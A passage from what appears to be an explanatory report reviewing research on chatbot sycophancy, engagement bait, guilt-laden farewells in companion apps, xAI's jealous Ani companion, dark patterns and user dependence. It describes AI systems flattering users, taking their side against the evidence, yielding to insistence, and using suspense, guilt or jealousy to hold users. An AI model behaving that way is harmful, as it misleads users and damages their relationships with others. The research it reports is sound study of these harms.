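That example comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the best-known study of the subject, published in *Science*. The researchers tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and the makers of Qwen, and used another language model to judge whether each reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

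On 3,027 general requests for advice, people had endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher, more than twice the human rate. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models endorsed the poster's conduct in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time. The paper's headline figure, that AI affirms users "49% more often than humans", seems to be the average of these three numbers (48, 51 and 47), so it means 49 percentage points.

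The Decoder describes someone who asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of bins was unfortunate. Models rarely told users outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed. A model answered that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

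The comparison may make the gap look wider than it is, because the endorsement rate leaves out replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to the advice questions counted. A model that usually set out both sides, but tended to approve when it did take a position, would get a high score.

The human answers also came from strangers, and a friend of Ruth's might take her side too. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* is Cheng and colleagues' reply to a critical letter in *Science*. In it, they accept that the right human comparison depends on the role a chatbot is supposed to play. They chose people with no stake in the matter because users often see AI as a neutral source. They leave open whether friends would have answered more like the models or less. A friend, though, has to live with the consequences of bad advice and may know the sister.

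### What one conversation does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum, where people had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had approved. Each participant then read either an approving or a disapproving reply. In the third, participants discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The flattering version of the chatbot endorsed users about as often as ordinary commercial models do.

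Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after flattery:

| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
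| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real quarrels, but willingness to repair still fell by half a point, or 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a flattering one. Friendly wording made no clear difference to these judgements. Neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI, although they then trusted the reply less.

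Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the flattering model more, in both competence and honesty, and said they were 13% more likely to return with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy having their good opinion of themselves confirmed. Many participants mistook flattery for fairness, describing the flattering models as "objective" or "honest". In the experiment with human and AI labels, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, so participants had less to weigh against their own version of events.

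The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so much of the difference may have come from disapproving replies making people more contrite. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. Among the 1,099 participants in its study of conflicts, a single conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Both results can be right, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. If so, merely failing to object would have much the same effect as flattery.

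### What people ask Claude

Experiments can't show how often chatbots flatter users or take their side in ordinary use, but Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives figures for Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered it for unique users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A Claude model then graded whether the chatbot had pushed back where necessary, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoken frankly.

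By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In some of these, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

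Anthropic found that users push back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% elsewhere, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. At those rates, the extra pushback would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a percentage point, so it explains little of the gap. Anthropic's other suggested explanation, that Claude is given only one side of the story, probably accounts for more of it.

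To reduce sycophancy, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave it a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic used this material to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. It then had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, with the earlier replies presented as their own. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts were clingy. The older Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, whereas Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout.

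The test is difficult, and halving the rate is a real improvement. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. A Claude model did the grading, and staff checked only a small part of its work by hand.

### Is sycophancy falling?

Anthropic's models have continued to improve on the company's own tests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it is slightly more often discouraging or moralising. Outside tests provide less evidence that the market as a whole is changing.

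For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no trend toward more or less of this among models released since 2024. However, their messages were about economic choices, while Anthropic's largest effort went into relationships.

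Klem and Peters tested four chatbots on Reddit quarrels and found that the way people reach a model matters. Researchers usually test models through an interface meant for software developers, while the public uses a website or app, where the company may add its own instructions. The table gives the share of sycophantic results on four measures combined:

| Model | Developers' interface | Public website |
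|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

For three of the four, the version most people use was more sycophantic, so the usual tests may understate how much sycophancy the public encounters. But the combined figures include softened criticism and sympathy for the user's feelings, which are often just good manners.

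*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scored yielding and sympathy separately and tested newer models. In each of 390 scenarios, a language model played a user who pressed for a particular answer over five messages. Grok 4.6 gave way in some respect in 26% of the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. Nearly all the failures came after the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have missed them. Failures were most common in scenarios about family and friends.

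These rates don't show how often the models yield in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately made the scenarios difficult. They wrote two versions of each and, where they could, kept one that a DeepSeek model had failed. Comparing the studies wouldn't reveal a trend either, because each defines sycophancy differently. The safest conclusion is that developers can reduce sycophancy when they try, and that it remains common in current models.

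### Less conflict with the chatbot, more with other people

When an assistant sides with Ruth against her sister, it reduces conflict in the conversation, but it worsens the conflict between the sisters if it makes Ruth less willing to apologise. This can happen without the assistant planning it, because training on users' approval takes account of Ruth's irritation when a reply contradicts her, but not of her sister's reaction, since her sister doesn't rate the replies.

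If her sister consulted the same model and it told both of them that they had done nothing wrong, each would have less reason to ring first. Klem and Peters asked models for one-word verdicts on 1,000 quarrels, each told once by the person whom Reddit users had found blameless and once from the other side. A model that clears both narrators is basing its verdict on who tells the story. DeepSeek's model cleared both in 82% of the quarrels through the developers' interface and 43% on the website. ChatGPT did so 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the developers' interface.

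Ibrahim and colleagues looked for longer-term effects on people's relationships. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it 12 times in three weeks. Users of the flattering version spent about as much time with other people as before, but at the end they rated their satisfaction with their real social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral version.

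Users of the neutral version felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. With the flattering version the difference was only 0.13, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the lower satisfaction, so resentment of particular people may not be the reason. In a separate experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with a flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand it, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. So a chatbot might keep a quarrel going without ever criticising the sister, if Ruth feels she has dealt with the matter and doesn't call. Neither research team tracked how long particular quarrels lasted.

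All this falls short of managing conflict to keep a user, as Ruth's assistant does when it keeps siding with her against the evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested for something close to this. A model broke their rule if it held on to its position, including one that favoured the user, after new evidence had undermined it. None of the eight models broke the rule in any run, although they did give way to insistence.

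### When warmth helps

People who confide in someone often want sympathy before advice, so a chatbot that challenged every complaint would not help many of them. The clinicians interviewed for *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026) disagreed about how much a chatbot should affirm a client. One thought the situation called for validation. Another objected that affirmation "doesn't challenge thinking", and several said it depends on timing, with support early and challenge later. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the same sympathetic words can be appropriate in one context and misleading in another, so better detectors alone won't settle when support becomes sycophancy.

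However, a model can acknowledge a user's feelings without taking their side. It can tell Ruth that being shut out of decisions about her father must hurt, and add that it doesn't know why her sister made them. Pulipaka and colleagues found that current models don't do this by default. When they instructed Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its rate of yielding fell from 64% to 7%, but in a separate set of 110 scenarios, the share of replies that ignored or distorted what users had confided rose from 5.5% to 42%. When the instruction asked for both firmness and warmth, the model yielded in 25% of scenarios and was no colder than it had been originally. The researchers had adjusted that instruction to suit their own scoring rules, so the result shows what is possible more than what would happen in general use.

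Even slanted advice can be useful. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make ten decisions each, some after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the experts surveyed, 82% had expected it to drive them apart. The chatbot supplied facts and considerations that users had missed, and users seem to have allowed for its bias. When the researchers made it more flattering, people ended up about as far apart as they would have been without it.

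This is good evidence that sycophantic advisers don't always make people more extreme. It is less reassuring about family quarrels, because a chatbot has information about investment that a user lacks, but almost all its information about Ruth's sister comes from Ruth.

### Do people prefer candour once they have tried it?

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose one to continue with. The flattering chatbot was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

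Over the three-week trial, users of the flattering version felt increasingly well understood, and this feeling grew faster than with the neutral version, although neither version had access to earlier conversations. Similar shares of people dropped out whichever chatbot they used. But the researchers paid participants to complete every session, so the dropout rates are weak evidence about whether people would have returned by choice.

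In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, participants rated an extra-flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The two studies' results fit together if people like some flattery and ordinary chatbots already supply about as much as they want. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot flattered them less than that, because the researchers used a second model to strip approving language from its replies, while Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-flattering chatbot flattered them more.

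If so, a company gains little by making its chatbot flatter everyone more. It might gain more by learning which style each user wants, since about 45% of the people who tried all three styles preferred one of the two that didn't flatter them.

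## Do chatbots on the market use suspense, guilt or jealousy to hold users?

Suspense, guilt and jealousy have appeared in chatbots on the market, but it is harder to find out why, because companies seldom explain. A company may have asked for the behaviour, training may have rewarded it, or the model may have picked it up from the fiction it learned to imitate.

### Teaser endings in ChatGPT

In early March 2026, people noticed that ChatGPT was ending its answers with a hook. MediaCat UK's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* describes a Reddit discussion of 7 March in which one user had asked ChatGPT about a wolf cut, a shaggy haircut. The reply ended by mentioning "one very specific mistake stylists make" that could ruin the cut, without saying what it was. Another reply offered to reveal a life-changing hack the user might have missed. Some users complained that the promised information didn't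 exist or never came. Within two days, people had posted guides to making ChatGPT stop.

In the economic models of suspense, a platform holds back an answer the user already wants and eventually gives it. A chatbot's teaser also raises the question. Someone asking about a haircut probably wasn't wondering about stylists' mistakes until the chatbot mentioned them.

OpenAI responded quickly. On 16 March, its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026) reported a visible difference the next day. In May, OpenAI replaced the model with one that also asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions.

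OpenAI did not explain in its release notes where the teasers came from, and it did not respond to MediaCat UK. The company had a motive to increase use, since people who use ChatGPT more are worth more to advertisers, and 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025. But it had the same motive in February and April, so the motive explains little about what happened in March.

The best evidence on the cause comes from an outsider's blog post, *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. The author asked GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question that had often produced teasers, 450 times without a system prompt. None of the answers contained a teaser, and neither did any of the 864 answers that eight OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models gave to more varied questions.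 On ChatGPT's website, the author still got teasers on 16 March but couldn't get any on 17 March. Several models also seemed to start and stop producing teasers at the same time, which one would expect if the company had edited shared instructions rather than trained each model separately.

The most likely cause is therefore an instruction that someone at OpenAI wrote, though not necessarily to produce teasers. An instruction to suggest a useful next step might have been enough. Even without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 71% of its answers, and the author accepts that training may have made it easy to get the models to write clickbait. The website may also have been running slightly different models from the ones the author tested. OpenAI described its fix as an update to the model, which could mean new training or new instructions. The cause is unconfirmed, and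 none of these accounts shows whether the teasers kept anyone talking for longer.

### Guilt at the goodbye

Companion apps have a more obvious moment to apply pressure, because many of their users say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for farewells in three sets of chatbot conversations. Users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones.

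The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, then the researchers sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app and sorted the replies that tried to hold the user into six tactics. Some replies told the user it was too soon to leave, or implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the goodbye and carried on.

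PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies to farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental wellness, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and the share of all 1,200 replies was 31%. Most conversations end without a farewell, so the share of all conversations that end with one of these tactics must be much lower. If users of the five apps say goodbye as often as people did in the three earlier datasets, that share would be between 4% and 9%.

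### Which goodbyes hold people

De Freitas and colleagues went on to run experiments with 3,300 American adults in all. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which the researchers had built on GPT-4. They then had to send a farewell, and the researchers randomly varied Jessie's reply. After that, people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did, and how often the apps had used each tactic:

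| Jessie's reply | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Average time after the reply | Average messages after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
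| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

All five tactics held users better than an ordinary goodbye. The paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement seems to refer to the number of messages users sent after the chatbot hinted at one more thing. Time spent chatting rose only about sixfold. The hint added between three and four short messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

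The hint works much like ChatGPT's teasers, and it kept people in the conversation more than twice as long as the plea not to leave, so suspense did better than guilt. People who received the hint reported more curiosity, which statistically accounted for their staying. Anger helped account for the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for the extra time, probably because people wrote a sharp reply and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment accounted for any of the effects. The needy plea seems to have made people less curious about what Jessie would say next.

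These explanations are less certain than the effects. Participants rated their feelings after the conversation ended, so their anger could have been a result of a long argument with Jessie as well as a cause of it. The researchers also didn't ask about politeness. When they read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, they classed 43% of people as polite, 31% as curious and 15% as negative. Three quarters said again that they wanted to leave. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough", and another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

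The comparison also favored the tactics. "Goodbye and take care" gives a person nothing to answer, while most of the other replies contain a question, a request or an offer. A friendly question about tomorrow's plans might also have kept people talking, and including one would have shown how much of the effect came from manipulation. The researchers also told participants when to say goodbye, so the participants had not decided for themselves to leave.

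Tactics that get a few more messages from a user tonight may lead to fewer visits later. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to speak badly of it. People also thought the company was more open to legal action. Needy and coercive wording had the worst effects. The experiment measured stated intentions rather than actual cancellations, but it suggests that guilt is a poor way to keep someone like Ruth, who has to leave each conversation content. Hinting at something interesting seems to serve a company better, which makes it more worrying than guilt.

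### Who made the apps clingy?

De Freitas and colleagues suspect that companies build these replies in, because the apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising or purchases that depend on people staying. They point out that the tactics appeared after only four exchanges and conclude that this must be how the apps normally behave. Flourish, which sold no paid extras at the time, didn't use the tactics. This fits their suspicion, but Flourish differs from the other apps in many ways, including its character's purpose.

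Some details suggest that the tactics were not carefully designed. More than half of the manipulative replies told users that they were leaving too soon or hurting the chatbot, which were the two least effective tactics in the experiment. A company that had tested replies to goodbyes, or a training process that rewarded whatever kept people talking after one, should have favoured the hint. Chai's app is further evidence against careful design, because it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five apps even though Chai Research is known to have selected replies for engagement.

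Role-play may also explain the farewells. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai have millions of characters, many written by users, and the researchers picked popular ones. A model playing a possessive boyfriend may object to a goodbye because possessive boyfriends in stories do. That can't be the whole explanation, because Replika presents a single companion that the company controls, and it used the tactics in nearly a third of its replies. A model can also learn neediness from stories without being given a needy character to play. Outsiders can't determine the cause without seeing the companies' instructions and training data.

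### Jealousy in the instructions

The cause is much clearer for Ani, an animated companion that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025. Users extracted and published Ani's instructions, and news outlets reported on them. The instructions told the model to play a girlfriend in a codependent relationship with the user, to expect the user's full adoration and to be extremely jealous. If the published text is genuine, Ani acts jealous because someone wrote instructions telling it to.

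The app also kept an affection score, which rose or fell depending on how the user treated Ani. Higher levels unlocked more intimate behaviour and new clothes. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, assessed Grok in January 2026. It reported that the companions were possessive and compared themselves with users' real friends, and that the app rewarded streaks of daily use.

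A chatbot that compares itself with a user's friends is acting much like Ruth's assistant when it takes her side against her sister, since either could leave the user with fewer people to talk to. But jealousy is almost the opposite of the assistant's occasional coolness. A jealous companion leaves users in no doubt that they are wanted, whereas the people in the experiments on attraction didn't know whether they were liked. With Ani, the suspense comes from the score and is like that of a video game, in which players know they are working towards the next level.

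People who choose Ani may well want a fictional jealous girlfriend. The instructions show that xAI wanted the character to be jealous, but they don't show that xAI expected jealousy to bring users back, or that jealousy had that effect.

### A catalogue of manipulative design

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, has made the broadest attempt to list such tactics. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, define dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine people's autonomy or well-being. They gathered patterns that earlier researchers had described in websites, games and robots, kept the 37 that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples.

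Some of the examples were certainly designed, because they are buttons and rewards rather than text generated by a model. Replika rewards users who log in every day for a week, and they can spend what they earn on clothes or furniture for their companion. When ChatGPT suggests a break after a long session, a large black button says "keep chatting", while the option to leave is small plain text that says "This was helpful". 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative 'Dark Patterns' of AI Chatbots* reports that a companion app called Cute AI made users choose between "no problem" and "still leave cruelly".

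One reported example combines suspense with a sales pitch. According to a 2024 complaint about Replika, cited by Joshi and colleagues, the chatbot sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that were unavailable when the user tried to open them. It then said that "maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together".

Other examples are less convincing. When someone asked about furniture for a certain style of room, ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions. Joshi and colleagues class this as prompting people to share more than they intended, but a useful recommendation seems to need that information. They also count ChatGPT's offer to help with a user's lab results as taking advantage of a worried person, although it advised the user to leave out their name and identity number. They acknowledge that follow-up questions can be helpful. Their definition also covers behaviour that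 nobody intended, so a chatbot's inclusion on the list is weak evidence about the company's motives.

Luria told 404 Media that dark patterns "aren't just common" but shape how people use all the major chatbots. The catalogue doesn't show how common they are, because the researchers collected illustrative examples and didn't count how often each pattern occurs. On variable rewards, the pattern closest to the pigeon experiments, they note that chatbots are already unpredictable and that a company could make them more so, but they name no company that has done this.

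### Do any of them adjust to the person?

None of the cases above shows a chatbot on the market learning which tactics work on a particular user, as Ruth's assistant does. ChatGPT gave much the same teasers to people asking about haircuts and people asking about photography, which is partly why users could recognise and compare them. Ani's affection score does respond to the individual user, but apparently by the same rules for everyone.

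The farewell study could not have detected this kind of adjustment to individual users. De Freitas and colleagues opened a new account or a fresh conversation each time so that an app's memory of one conversation wouldn't affect the next. They therefore measured how the apps behave without any history of the user. An app that became needier with users who respond to neediness, and stopped with those who find it creepy, would have produced the same results as one that treats everyone alike.

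Joshi and colleagues include two patterns that come closer. The first is persuasion adapted to a person's inferred personality or to whatever has worked on that person before, which they describe as a risk without giving an example. The second is targeting people when they are vulnerable. They say they have no evidence that companies do this, but that a system optimised for engagement might still end up drawing on a user's most intimate disclosures.

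ChatGPT has used personal memories in goodbyes to users. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes a TikTok craze in which people told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app and posted its answer. Its farewells recalled dates, events and shared habits, and one counted "roughly 900 instances of the word CHAT" in the user's history. One woman captioned her video "How could I ever delete this app????", though she later explained that it was a trend. The farewells show that a chatbot can make leaving feel personal when prompted, but not that ChatGPT was trying to keep anyone or that anyone stayed because of them. People also presumably posted only the most touching ones.

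The memory that such adjustment would need is also improving. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users a version that draws more on their past chats, and let all users see which memories and conversations helped personalise a reply. The company warns that this list may not include every factor behind a reply. The list might show Ruth that a reply drew on an old conversation about her sister, but not that the assistant took her side because she tends to come back when it does.

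## Do users become dependent, and are they content?

Ruth talks to her assistant five nights a week. That is heavy use, but people use many things heavily because those things are good. She may also be attached to the assistant, meaning she feels close to it and would be sad to lose it. She is dependent on it only if she would find it hard to stop, or if the conversations displace things she values more. Even if she is dependent, her use may not be harming her, since it may not make her lonelier or more depressed.

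Surveys can't easily show whether chatbots cause any of this, because people who are already lonely or anxious may use chatbots more. Experiments that randomly assign people to different chatbots avoid this problem.

### A month with a warmer or cooler chatbot

The most informative trials come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report on 3,534 British adults who talked to versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The warmer, relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the person, while the cooler versions were formal and impersonal.

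The researchers made these versions by altering the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They collected pairs of replies, one warm and one distant, and used them to train a further list of numbers, *v*. Adding *v* to the activations made warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely. During the trials, the model ran with

new activations = original activations + *λv*

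where *λ* was −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. This let the researchers adjust warmth in even steps, like the dose of a drug. It was also harder for participants to undo. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, models that had only written instructions to be warm or cool shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while the altered model shifted by less than 0.25.

In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned each person to discuss either emotional matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot with or without summaries of their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so comparisons between a month and a single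 session are weaker evidence than comparisons between versions.

### Liking and wanting come apart

People usually want to repeat what they like, but gamblers and drug users can want something more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot after each session. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. The table compares the warmer versions with the cooler ones on scales from 0 to 100:

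| Rating | Warmer minus cooler | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Felt understood | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Sad at parting | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end only |

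Slightly more than half of the fall from 11 points to 4 came from people growing to like the cool versions, which had seemed dull at first. The cool versions gained 0.19 points per session, while the warm ones lost 0.17, or only about three points over the month. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers who train on people's first impressions will overestimate how much warmth people want in the long run.

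Sadness at parting rose by about two points a week on average. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good, so some of it may have been ordinary sadness at an ending. Excitement also fades while attachment grows in a good marriage. The researchers were more concerned that people felt less understood as they became sadder to leave.

They also tested behaviour by telling participants at the end that the servers would be shut down, then letting them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. 44% said goodbye, even though it took time and earned them nothing extra. The odds were about twice as high as after a single session, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye at that point. People who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9), so they weren't only being polite. But many people also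 said goodbye to the coldest version, and the rate did not clearly differ on average between the warmer and cooler versions.

None of this measured whether people would come back by choice, because the researchers set the timetable and paid participants for each week. The closest measure was a question about seeking AI companionship in future. Using a warm version for a month increased people's intention to do so, but a single session had no clear effect on that intention a month later.

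### How many people were affected?

Kirk and colleagues then estimated how each person's liking for the chatbot and sadness at parting from it changed over time. Both rose for 45% of people and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the chatbot more but became less sad at parting. The remaining 23% came to like it less but became sadder at parting, which the researchers describe as a signal that dependency is forming.

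The 23% includes everyone whose trends pointed in those directions, however slightly, so it is not a rate of dependence. The pattern was also common among people with a cool version. The paper's figures imply that about 21% of them showed it, compared with 25% of people with a warm version, which is one extra person for every 23 given a warm version. The gap was wider between people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version and people who discussed policy with a cool one, with one extra person for every 11. Because the researchers assigned versions and topics at random, these differences are good evidence that warmth and emotional conversation cause the pattern. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment relies on different signs, so it can't be compared with the 23%.

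Ruth is more like the 45%, who have little reason to complain or leave. They may simply have found something worth having. The trial can't show whether they are dependent as well as content, because it didn't measure what the conversations replaced or whether anyone had trouble stopping.

### The best dose was a moderate one

The chatbot's appeal and users' attachment to it rose with warmth up to about *λ* = 0.5 and were lower at *λ* = 1. Users' sense that the chatbot was a friend and their wish for AI companionship in future also peaked at about *λ* = 0.5. The trial used only five settings, so the true peak could be at a somewhat higher or lower *λ*.

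A peak changes what training would do. If more warmth always pleased people more, a system rewarded for pleasing them would grow warmer until someone noticed, much as GPT-4o's flattery became obvious. Suppose instead that

appeal = *aλ* − *bλ*²

with *a* and *b* both positive. Appeal then improves until *λ* reaches *a*/(2*b*), and a step in either direction from there lowers the reward. Training that kept whatever scored better would settle near that setting, and a tester would see only a moderately friendly chatbot. Since appeal and attachment peaked together, a company that rewarded appeal alone would also get close to the most attachment it could produce.

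Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a *λ* of 0.28, not far from the peak. This doesn't show that developers were looking for the peak, because training on first impressions would also make models more relationship-seeking.

The curve is an average, and people may differ in how much warmth they like. Suppose half of them prefer a warmth of 0.2 and half prefer 0.8, and that a chatbot's appeal falls by *b* times the squared distance from a person's preferred setting. A chatbot fixed at 0.5 then loses 0.09*b* of its appeal with every user, while one that learns and matches each person's preference loses none.

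In the trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it. They clearly noticed the memory, though. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember them, people gave 83.6 out of 100 with memory and 33.0 without. This is evidence that being remembered isn't what draws people in. It doesn't show whether adjusting *λ* as the person's reactions changed would, because each person's chatbot stayed at the same *λ* all month. The chatbot could use its memory to mention a sick dog, for example, but not to become warmer or cooler in response to the person.

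Ruth's assistant also adjusts how it handles doubt and disagreement, and the trial gives no such curve for either. Nor can the trial fully separate warmth from flattery. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at *λ* = −1.5 to 89% at *λ* = 1.5, so some of what people liked in the warmer versions may have been agreement.

### Did the conversations do people any good?

Before and after the month, participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties. The difference between the warm and cool versions was 0.00 standard deviations (±0.05) for emotional health and 0.04 (±0.06) for social health. These margins of error rule out all but a small average effect over four weeks. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm version, by 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit also shrank.

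People who discussed emotional matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed policy were better off, and those who discussed emotions were about the same. A month of emotional conversations may therefore have failed to help people rather than harmed them, though this is one of the comparisons that the researchers did not randomise.

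OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of the same length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The revised paper reports no significant effect of any of these assignments on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Each of the nine groups had only about 109 people, so the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those in the British trial.

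People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this doesn't show that the extra use caused them. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic, while participants decided how much longer to use the chatbot. Someone having a lonely month may talk to a chatbot for longer because of it. The trial also can't show whether participants would have been better off without a chatbot, because everyone had one.

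### Loneliness now and loneliness later

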